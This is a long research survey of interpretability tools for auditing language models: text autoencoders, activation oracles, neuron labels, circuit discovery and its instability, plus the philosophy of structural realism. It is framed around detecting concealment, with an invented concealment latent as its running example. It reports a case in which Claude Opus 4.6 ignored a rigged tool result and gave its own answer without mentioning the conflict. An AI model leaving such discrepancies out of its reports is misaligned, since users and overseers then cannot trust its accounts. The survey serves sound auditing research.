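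One example is a rhyming couplet. Claude Opus 4.6 received a first line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited this description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, although it worked only about half the time.

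An auditor who uses this method no longer has a catalogue to search in advance. Instead of entries, the auditor gets sentences that the verbaliser writes about individual activations, and it may write a different sentence if run again on the same activation. Free text can express ideas for which a sparse autoencoder has no latent. But the verbaliser has limited space, leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained and sometimes invents details, so its failure to mention concealment is weak evidence that there was none.

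An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether that model thinks it is being tested (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026, *Building Better Activation Oracles*). It is usually trained on a mix of questions with known answers, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the text before or after the recorded activations. An auditor can ask it directly about concealment, but the question itself may prompt a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of a question moved their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. An oracle may also infer the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, and the auditor would then learn little beyond what the transcript already showed.

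### The return of the neuron

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a Goodfire essay of October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, for going back to neurons. He had helped make the case against them. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found an image-model circuit that became a standard example of superposition. He later started OpenAI's neuron-labelling project, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He now thinks that he and others misread the early evidence.

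One famous neuron in the image model responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now believes it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. He explains many other neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things as having extended a single original function. For example, a language-model neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain that letter pair.

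In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron's positive and negative activations count separately. The percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes, what one counts as a single job, and which labelling tool one uses. For example, a neuron for the Titanic was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", but its jobs seemed unrelated because the tool had looked only at the preceding text.

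In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed the essay with measurements on another model, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Such a model sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

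They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, which they tested in three ways. Using a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. A model could also use the description to write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of text.

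Random text is an easy contrast because most of it is unrelated to a neuron's subject. The simulation test is more demanding, since the model's predictions recover only if the simulated strengths are roughly right. But all three tests favour strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that they can describe weaker activations less precisely, so their descriptions might miss a faint sign of concealment.

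Work at Anthropic partly supports the idea. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" when a prompt concerns either a Gospel writer or John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Its automatic label describes only when it is active and doesn't mention John.

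Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. This resembles DeepMind's result with latents. If auditors have labelled examples, a detector trained on them will often beat units they pick by reading the units' labels, whichever method supplies the units.

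### Objections to the neuron results

*Media Monitor* lists three researchers who think Cammarata's essay promises too much. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), he also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far and that the findings are not a full solution.

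Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Someone could have a good label for almost every neuron and still not know how the neurons together produce an answer.

The number of neurons involved makes this harder. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) asked how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. Even if all of these had accurate labels, an auditor could not read that many for a single token and would need another method to choose the ones that matter.

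The same study weakens Goodfire's pruning result but does not overturn it. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, but they did not prune another expert that is always active. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss, which is still a small share.

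The choice of texts the researchers used is another worry. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that an explanation should hold up in unfamiliar situations, and suggests testing it on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Auditors have good reason to want such tests, since ordinary text may contain few situations in which a model would pursue a hidden objective. Goodfire had not replied in the comments on either post. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to check the 90% estimate.

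### One finding in latents, text and neurons

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic investigated a case in which the model ignored a tool's output. A user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

To see why, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular output. Latents for "ends in 91" were active while Claude read the problem, before it called the tool. They influenced the final answer more than a latent for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's output. Claude had apparently worked out an answer in advance and relied on that answer instead of the tool's.

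The researchers had reached the same explanation from natural language autoencoder descriptions and used the latents to check it. They did not repeat the analysis with neurons, so the right-hand column is a prediction based on how neurons work.

| Part of the finding | In text | In neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Kept, and more specific: an answer of 491 worked out in advance | Possibly a theme shared by many neurons |
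| Direction | Replaced: the text has no fixed direction, but editing it produces one | Kept as a weighted sum over neurons |
| Effect | Open to testing by editing the text and steering | Open to testing by switching neurons off |
| Detector | Replaced by a search of the descriptions | Kept, if the detector is a linear probe |

The neuron column follows from some simple arithmetic. Each neuron adds its activation aᵢ times a fixed vector wᵢ to the model's running activation, so the amount that one layer's neurons add along a latent's direction d is

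Σᵢ aᵢ (wᵢ · d)

Suppose three neurons have activations of 2, 1 and 4, and the products wᵢ · d are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1. Together the neurons add 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.9 along d. As in the three-axis example, a linear probe that measures this amount gives the same result whether the contribution is described in terms of the neurons or the latent. But the neurons' labels need not resemble the latent's label. In a real model, the sum might include thousands of neurons, and earlier layers and other components also add to the running activation.

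Text has no such formula. An auditor could change "491" to "492" in a description and compute a direction from the two reconstructions, as the researchers did with the rabbit and the mouse. But that direction might differ from the latent's direction, and another description of the same activation might give a third.

A detector also has to match the behaviour the auditor cares about. An alarm on "ends in 91" would miss the same fault in a problem whose answer was 350. Searching the descriptions for answers worked out in advance might find both, but nobody has measured how often it would.

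### New descriptions and real disagreements

Some differences between these accounts are only in wording. A sparse autoencoder might give "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" a latent each, while Cammarata treats them as one neuron's function and offshoots of it. If the two accounts match on when the neuron is active and what happens when someone switches it off, they don't conflict about the model. An auditor would then have to change the label but could keep the measurements.

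The accounts disagree about the model when they predict different results for the same experiment. Cammarata and Olah originally interpreted their circuit as spreading a car signal across neurons for dogs, with later neurons recovering it from the combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads this combination. If he is right, removing the combination while leaving each neuron's ordinary role intact should not affect how the network recognises cars, whereas the original interpretation predicts a large effect.

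Counting readable neurons won't settle whether combinations of neurons matter. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible reason for a neuron to respond to unrelated things. Two features could lie at right angles to each other in a space of two neurons, but at 45 degrees to each neuron's axis. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though there is room for each feature to have its own neuron. A model could also have mostly readable neurons and still carry some information only in their combinations. Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations is an open question. An auditor's list of neurons, however well labelled, might therefore contain no entry for a concept that the model represents only as a combination.

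The tool case may also contain a disagreement of this kind. The text descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that Claude had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user. The latents for "ends in 91" and "ends in 92" are not evidence for either reading. An auditor with only the latents could correctly explain where the answer came from but would have no reason to ask about concealment.

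No published study seems to have taken findings stated in latents, restated them in both neurons and text for the same model, and measured how many of their names, directions, effects and detectors carry over. The main results come from different models: DeepMind's from Gemma, Goodfire's from Qwen, Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron from Llama, and Anthropic's text descriptions from Claude. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did compare text descriptions with latents and found strong agreement, but the descriptions often made more specific claims than could be confirmed from the latents.

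Anthropic has released trained natural language autoencoders for several open models, so outside researchers could attempt the full comparison. For the invented latent 20,117, they would need to check which transcripts each method flags as well as how many, because two detectors that each catch 80 of 100 concealing transcripts might share as few as 60.

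## Whether circuits and causal effects are more stable than labels

If a new seed or method can change the entries in a catalogue, an auditor might prefer to rely on what the parts of a model do. The architecture fixes some of those parts, including the attention heads, which move information between token positions, and the MLP blocks, which contain the neurons. These parts stay the same however the model is later decomposed. If experiments show which heads and blocks produce a behaviour, that finding could still hold after the labels change.

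Some causal findings are more stable than others. A measured effect usually holds up when someone repeats the same experiment, but a claim to have found the mechanism behind a behaviour often doesn't, because many different circuits can pass the same tests.

### How researchers find a circuit

A standard test task is indirect object identification. Given "When Anna and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Anna". To study how it does this, researchers draw the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and whose edges connect each component's output to the inputs of later ones. A circuit is a small set of edges that is enough for the model to do most of the task when researchers disable the rest.

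The basic experiment is activation patching, which Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt, and the researchers store its activations.
2. In the corrupt run, it processes a changed prompt that lacks the relevant information, for example one with different names.
3. In the patched run, it processes the original prompt again, but one component or edge carries its value from the corrupt run.

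Suppose the model scores "Anna" 3.0 higher than "Ben" in the clean run, but only 1.2 higher after a patch to one edge. On this prompt, the patch lowers the difference by 1.8.

ACDC, an automated method, goes through the edges one at a time. It removes edge e from the current circuit C if

KL(p_full ‖ p_C without e) < τ

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predictions of the circuit without e are from the full model's. The researcher sets the threshold τ, and a larger τ gives a smaller but less accurate circuit. Since testing every edge is slow, edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest estimates.

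Every step involves a choice. Researchers can replace a value with zero, with an average or with the value from a corrupt run. They can corrupt the prompt and measure the output in several ways, and they can choose any cut-off.

### How far the analyst's choices matter

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much these choices affect a statement that a company might have to file under the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to describe the systems' general logic. Two competent analysts with the same model and tool ought to file compatible descriptions. Mahale registered the analysis plan in advance, took every option from published work, and studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges.

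| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective that the search uses to score edges | 7 |
| What replaces the value of a removed edge | 7 |
| How to corrupt the prompts | 4 |
| Metric for judging the finished circuit | 4 |
| Threshold that sets the circuit's size | 3 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Seed, which decides which prompts to sample | 5 |

Some replacement methods don't use corrupted prompts, so the plan contained 18,480 combinations. One of the seven objectives crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in just over half of these, and the remaining 7,561 produced 3,218 different circuits.

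A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim. The main version recorded whether the circuit lay mostly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed, so there were nine possible claims. With N combinations, of which n_c lead to claim c, the chance that two of them lead to different claims is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

This flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the combinations, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. These two claims contradict each other about where the same model does the same task. Mahale proposed that a claim is fit to file only if at least 80% of defensible analyses agree on it, the most lenient of the plan's three tolerances.

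However, much of the 73.2% comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, which is nearly a third of the model, so different descriptions are to be expected. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same claim, which, judging by the counts, was the most common one. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the claim, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random sets of edges. The circuits therefore contain real information about the model, but two analysts would still disagree about early, middle or late layers more than a quarter of the time.

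Standardising the metric still left a flip rate of 59.4%, and standardising any other single choice left it at 70% or higher. The metric affected the claims most but explained only 0.7% of the variation in circuit size. Most of that variation came from how the analyst replaced values and corrupted prompts, so a standards body that looked only at the circuits would probably standardise those choices instead of the metric.

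The study covers one small model and one task, and 52% of the surviving combinations came from a single metric. Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia 160M but not run it when the paper appeared.

### Whether different circuits behave alike

Two circuits with few edges in common might still do the same computation. In Mahale's experiment, the median pair shared only 4% of their combined edges. Mahale also compared the circuits' behaviour and found that the two circuits in a pair were either both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts.

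That sounds moderate, but two circuits that are usually right will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The following invented numbers for 1,000 prompts come close to Mahale's averages:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 521 | 179 | 700 |
| **A wrong** | 219 | 81 | 300 |
| **Total** | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

The circuits agree on 521 + 81 = 602 prompts, or 0.602. If their successes were unrelated, they would both be right on 0.70 × 0.74 = 0.518 of prompts and both wrong on 0.30 × 0.26 = 0.078, so they would agree on 0.596 anyway. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

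κ = (0.602 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596) ≈ 0.015

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mahale's kappa was also 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit got right was almost no help in predicting which ones the other got right.

Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable, but the evidence is weaker at both ends of the size range. The least accurate circuits were right on about 51% of prompts, which is no better than guessing if the choice is between two names, so there was little shared skill to measure. The most accurate were right on about 95% and agreed on about 92%, so their kappa mostly measures whether a few errors fall on the same prompts.

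Another prediction in the plan was that claims would differ more often than behaviour, by more than 10 percentage points. Across all the circuits, claims differed in 73% of pairs and behaviour on 40% of prompts, a gap of 33 points. But when Mahale held size fixed, the gap was 10 points or less at six of the ten sizes. At five of those six, it was negative, so behaviour differed more often than claims. The overall gap came from circuits of 500 to 2,000 edges, so it doesn't support a general statement that written claims exaggerate the differences between circuits.

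Makou and colleagues found much more agreement in behaviour. They gave five Pythia models a copying task, in which the model sees A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C, and has to produce D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control. They extracted three circuits for each model and condition, 75 in total. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared about 39% of their combined edges, and two from different bands shared about 37%.

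These differences hardly affected what the circuits did. Edges that appeared in most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in all but the smallest model. Edges that appeared for only one band helped the other bands 81–97% as much as their own. The researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two rules that used different components, and the same tests detected the difference. The agreement on the copying task is therefore unlikely to result from the tests being unable to distinguish circuits.

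Both studies may be right. Makou and colleagues used one search method and one threshold for each model, and in all but the smallest model every circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Mahale included the full range of published settings, and some of the resulting circuits barely did the task. An auditor should therefore check that a circuit does the task before comparing it with another.

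That check can overstate a circuit's accuracy, because researchers often keep every outgoing connection of a chosen component, including those the search rejected. In the copying study, this raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

### Why a patching test accepts several circuits

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, each pass the name "Anna" to the output, and either one is enough. A pruning method that tests A first removes it, because the output doesn't change. It then keeps B, because removing both heads would break the behaviour. A method that starts with B keeps A instead. Both circuits pass the test, and more prompts won't show which is correct, because the model uses both heads.

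*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination, where several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine its value uniquely. In the example, the effects of removing A, B or both are identifiable. Removing either one alone changes nothing, and removing both causes failure. Two different answers to what "the circuit" is fit these results, so it is not identifiable.

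In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The search found 85 sub-networks that reproduced XOR perfectly. Each allowed an average of 536 ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

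Not all of these explanations are different algorithms, since the researchers counted the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate explanation. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so networks that perform more tasks may have fewer alternative explanations. Nobody can run the same count on a language model, and it is unclear how far these results apply to one.

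Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that changes in a circuit between runs don't prove it is unidentifiable. Some of the change is noise that more data or a better method could remove. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced this noise by following each activation more closely as the input changes from corrupt to clean. Their circuits overlapped across fresh samples of prompts as much as those from the leading gradient method, and often more. Neither more data nor a better method would help with heads A and B.

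### Matching a network to an algorithm

Some researchers start from an algorithm instead of a circuit. They guess that the model computes an intermediate value, such as whether a noun is plural, and look for it in the activations. To test the guess, they run the model on a base prompt and a source prompt, copy the suspected value from the source run into the base run, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The value may be spread over many neurons, so before copying it they use an alignment map to rewrite the activation in new coordinates.

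The result depends heavily on which maps researchers allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm for its task, some invertible map matches the two. In their experiments, flexible maps reached near-perfect scores on indirect object identification even for models with random weights.

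This proof doesn't cover linear maps, the only kind most researchers allow. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also produce false matches. It describes a hypothetical model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" based on whether the subject is singular or plural. The model also has one extra neuron that records grammatical gender but affects nothing.

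Some made-up values show how this can mislead. Let g be the gender neuron, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and let n be the activation that controls the verb, with "is" below zero and "are" above. Both nouns are singular, so n = −0.5 for each. A map turned by 45 degrees has the coordinates

u = (g + n)/√2 and v = (n − g)/√2

If we copy u from the "woman" prompt into the "man" prompt and keep v, translating back gives n = (u + v)/√2 = (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5, and the model switches from "is" to "are". The model never uses gender to choose the verb, but the swap makes it look as if it does, because the map has connected a direction that distinguishes the prompts to another that changes the output. Sutter and colleagues found such features in trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

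In this example, anyone can check that copying u changes the verb. The model does not use gender to choose the verb, although the copying experiment seems to suggest that it does.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the general approach by arguing that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps, and that the right class depends on what the explanation is for. In one network that judged whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, rotating the activations was enough to reveal a simple algorithm, which is more informative than finding one with an unrestricted map. An auditor who relies on such a match should say which maps were allowed and try them on a model with random weights, though this control may not catch a parasite feature.

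### Comparing models without choosing a circuit

Sometimes it is enough to know whether two models do a task in the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a test for this that doesn't require describing what either model does.

Their method makes variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the behaviour, on the assumption that these variants still work in the same way. It then checks whether two variants of one model have more similar activations than a variant of each model, where "similar" means that a linear map can turn one set into the other. It makes this comparison once from each model's side, adds up how often the variants of the same model were closer, and repeats the process n times to get a total s. The score, called congruity, is

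1 − |s/n − 1|

If the models work alike, each comparison is like a coin toss, so s/n and congruity are both about 1. If variants of the same model are always closer, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

The researchers first tried this on a task with known answers. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, and built 100 transformers for each. Models with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between the four algorithms based on sorting, but only 0.01 between those four and the two based on counting. On indirect object identification, average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families. This fits earlier research in which the two families used different circuits.

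These results suggest that the method for doing a task can stay the same when the circuit diagram changes, much as a subspace can recur when its latents don't. But the test still needs some circuit discovery, because Sun and Toneva made variants of the language models by altering components that earlier studies had placed outside the circuit. Any error in those studies would carry over. The score also doesn't identify the shared method. If several explanations fit a small model, showing that a large model works similarly doesn't help the auditor choose between them. An auditor could use the test to look for changes after a model update, but would still have to remeasure any effect that the audit relies on.

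### Effects and mechanisms

Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example to show what different kinds of evidence support. If activations at one layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, refusal can be read from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the activations affect refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks.

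For latent 20,117, the invented entry for concealing information, an effect claim might read: "Subtracting this vector at layer 20 reduced concealment from 40% to 25% on these 500 prompts, and random vectors of the same length reduced it to 39%." Anyone with the model, the vectors and the prompts can repeat this test. If the next catalogue has no such latent, the vector is still saved and the result still holds. The claim "This latent is how the assistant conceals information" is much stronger, because it implies that no other account fits the evidence equally well.

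An average effect can be reliable even when the circuit built from such effects is not. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured the exact effects of single edges in GPT-2 small and found that they varied between prompts by about half their average size. Over 100 independent prompts, the standard error of the average would then be 0.5/√100, or 5% of its size. But if two edges have average effects of 1.02 and 0.98 and the cut-off is 1.00, errors of that size could move the first below the cut-off and the second above it. The circuit would then change even though both measurements were nearly right.

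Gradient estimates make this worse because they often varied by more than their average. Across all models and tasks, circuits from resampled data had an average overlap of 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

A claim about a causal effect has to include the conditions it was measured under, because a different intervention can give a different answer. *FlyHack* (2026) tested ten models of the fly's visual system by replacing the value of each connection with zero, an average or a value from another input. For each of two behaviours, only about five to seven of the twenty strongest connections stayed in the top twenty under all three methods.

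The wording of prompts can matter as much. Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit from GPT-2 small for each prompt in a grammar task. The circuits fell into two groups according to sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found that paraphrasing made less difference, but they averaged over many prompts and did not paraphrase the grammar task. An auditor who has measured an effect with one template should at least try several others before relying on the result.

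A finding of no effect needs the most caution. Head A was supplying the answer, but removing it alone changed nothing because head B could supply the answer too. In real models, other heads sometimes increase their contribution when researchers disable an important one. If switching off latent 20,117 doesn't reduce concealment, the assistant may be able to conceal things in another way. The auditor can record that result, but would also have to switch off groups of latents before arguing that this one plays no part in concealment.

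## The philosophical case for trusting relations over labels

Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about what scientists keep when they abandon a successful theory. One answer is that such a theory is often wrong about which things exist but right about how they are related. If the same is true of feature catalogues, auditors should expect later researchers to drop many of the labels, and should trust the relations between the parts more. This advice is good only for some relations, because anyone can find almost any pattern of relations in a large enough collection of parts.

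### Successful theories about things that do not exist

Scientific realists hold that our best theories are at least roughly true, even about things nobody can observe, such as electrons. Their main argument is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, replied with examples from history. In the 1830s and 1840s, physicists explained light as vibrations in the ether, a medium thought to fill all of space. Ether theories accounted for reflection, refraction and polarisation, and Augustin Fresnel's version predicted a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow, which experimenters found. Laudan judged these theories more successful at the time than atomic theories, yet physicists now accept atoms and reject the ether. He listed twelve successful theories that scientists later abandoned, including the phlogiston theory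 of combustion and the caloric theory of heat.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) sets out the argument roughly as follows. Philosophers call it the pessimistic induction.

1. Many successful theories of the past had central terms that, according to present science, refer to nothing.
2. Present theories are not different in kind from those theories.
3. We should therefore expect scientists to drop some of today's central terms too, and should not believe that today's theories are even approximately true.

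Several philosophers object that the argument leaves out base rates. Twelve abandoned theories would be alarming if there had been only 15 successful ones, but not if there had been 1,200, and nobody knows how to count successful theories. A weaker conclusion doesn't depend on the count. Fresnel's success alone shows that a theory can make surprising, correct predictions about a thing that does not exist. Similarly, a detector built on the invented latent 20,117 could work well even if the model has no single unit for concealing information.

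Many realists respond by defending only mature theories that have predicted something new. That defence would not cover most catalogue labels, because interpretability is a young field and a label is usually tested by checking whether it fits more passages of the kind that produced it.

### Fresnel's equations after the ether

In 1989 John Worrall revived a different response, which he found in Henri Poincaré's work. Physicists dropped Fresnel's ether but kept his equations.

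When light hits a glass surface, some of it is reflected and the rest bends into the glass. Let i be the angle of the incoming beam and r the angle of the bent one, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. Let I and R be the amplitudes of the incoming and reflected light. If the light vibrates at right angles to the plane that contains the beams, then, leaving out the sign,

R/I = sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

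and if it vibrates within that plane,

R/I = tan(i − r) / tan(i + r)

A beam that reaches ordinary glass at 45 degrees bends to about 28 degrees. The first ratio is then about 0.30. Brightness is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the glass reflects about 9% of this light. The second ratio is about 0.09, so the glass reflects less than 1% of the light vibrating in the plane. At about 56 degrees, i + r reaches 90 degrees, the tangent in the second equation becomes infinite, and this second reflection disappears.

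Fresnel took I and R to describe the motion of ether particles. In James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, as physicists now understand it, they are the strengths of an oscillating electric field. Both theories give the same equations and the same 9%. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure. This position, called structural realism, explains why Fresnel's theory worked even though scientists later rejected its account of what exists.

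However, equations can't be used to predict anything unless someone knows that i and r are angles of light beams and that R² gives the brightness. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, answer that structural realists also keep a theory's observable content, and give up only its account of what the unobservable things are. An auditor would do the equivalent by keeping the saved vector, the layer, the prompts and the rule for deciding what counts as concealment. Without these, a statement that one part of a model inhibits another is of little use.

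Fresnel's equations are also unusual in having survived unchanged. Worrall accepts that old equations more often return as approximations, as Newton's do within general relativity. Kyle Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, gives an example in which the equation survived but arguably the structure did not. Francis Galton, who studied heredity in the nineteenth century, held that a person inherits material directly from every generation of ancestors. On each side of the family, the parent contributes 1/4, the grandparents together 1/8, the great-grandparents 1/16, and so on. Galton's law still predicts averages in some populations, but geneticists no longer think these fractions describe how inheritance works.

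Stanford quotes the historian Robert Olby on how Galton's law differs from the modern theory of inheritance. Under Galton's law, a grandparent's unusual trait appears on average at one-eighth of its strength in the grandchildren. Under the modern theory, one grandchild in eight inherits the gene for it. Both theories give the same average, but they differ in how the trait is distributed among the grandchildren.

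An auditor could make a similar mistake with a measured effect. Suppose subtracting a vector reduces the number of facts an assistant conceals by one-eighth. The assistant might be slightly more open in every conversation, or completely open in one conversation out of eight and unchanged in the rest. Either way, the average would stay the same if the feature catalogue changed, but the auditor can't tell from the average alone which of these is happening.

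### How much structuralism an auditor needs

Structural realism comes in two forms. Epistemic structural realists hold that we can know only the structure of the unobservable world. They allow that there may be objects with a nature of their own, but hold that science does not reveal that nature. Ontic structural realists, such as James Ladyman and Steven French, hold that the world basically consists of structure, and that objects with their own natures are not fundamental.

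An auditor needs only part of the first. To decide whether a claim should stay in a safety case, the auditor has to know how well the evidence supports it, not whether a concealment feature exists over and above its relations to other things. The auditor need only accept that some claims about relations have better support than the labels do, not that structure is all anyone can know about a model.

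Neural networks also differ from the unobservable entities of physics because developers can read every weight and activation. Nothing is hidden in the way an electron's inner nature might be, but developers don't know how to group the numbers into meaningful parts. For networks, then, structural realism is better understood as advice about which claims to trust than as a limit on what people can find out.

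### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell defended an early form of structural realism in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). He argued that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this would amount to knowing almost nothing.

Newman first defines two systems as having the same structure if their members can be paired off so that two members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. One of his examples is a group of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, while the other two pairs have never met. If we draw a dot for each person and a line for each acquaintance, we get a ring.

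"Among these four people, acquaintance forms a ring" is an informative claim, and a few questions would show whether it is true. Replacing "acquaintance" with "some relation" makes the claim true of any four people, even strangers. In logic, any list of pairs counts as a relation, so we can define one that holds between the first and second, the second and third, the third and fourth, the fourth and first, and no others. That relation forms a ring, and we could define it for any four stones as well, so the second claim establishes only that there are enough objects.

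Russell's view seemed to allow only the claim that *some* relation with a given pattern exists, since we would know nothing about the relation except its pattern. Such a relation always exists as long as the number of objects is right.

Modern structural realists often express a theory's structure in a Ramsey sentence, which replaces each name for something unobservable with "some property". For example, "radium atoms that decay make a Geiger counter click" becomes "there are two properties such that anything with both makes a Geiger counter click". Ramsey sentences face the same difficulty. Frigg and Votsis explain that if such a sentence is true, all we can infer about the unobservable things is roughly how many there are. An auditor who removed every label from a catalogue in this way, and kept only the claim that some internal parts fit the observed behaviour, would learn little more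 than black-box tests could show.

The proof by Sutter and colleagues about unrestricted alignment maps raises the same problem for neural networks. If researchers can always find a match, finding one gives them no information about the network they are studying.

### Restricting the claim to causal relations

The usual reply to Newman is that only some relations count, such as causal ones or those that reflect real divisions in nature, and not arbitrary lists of pairs. Newman had considered a version of this reply and thought that separating real relations from merely listed ones would mean treating importance as a basic notion that needs no explanation, which he found absurd. Russell conceded in a letter that he had never really meant that we know only structure. He had also assumed, for instance, that perceptions are continuous in space and time with their causes.

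Later versions of the reply, which restrict structural claims to natural relations, may bring back the problem that structural realism was meant to solve, because scientists' views about which divisions are natural have changed along with their theories. And anyone who can tell which relations are natural seems to know more than structure. In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis defends Russell by denying that Newman showed structural claims to be uninformative. In his view, Russell meant the particular relations between physical causes that produce the relations between our perceptions, not just any relations with the right pattern.

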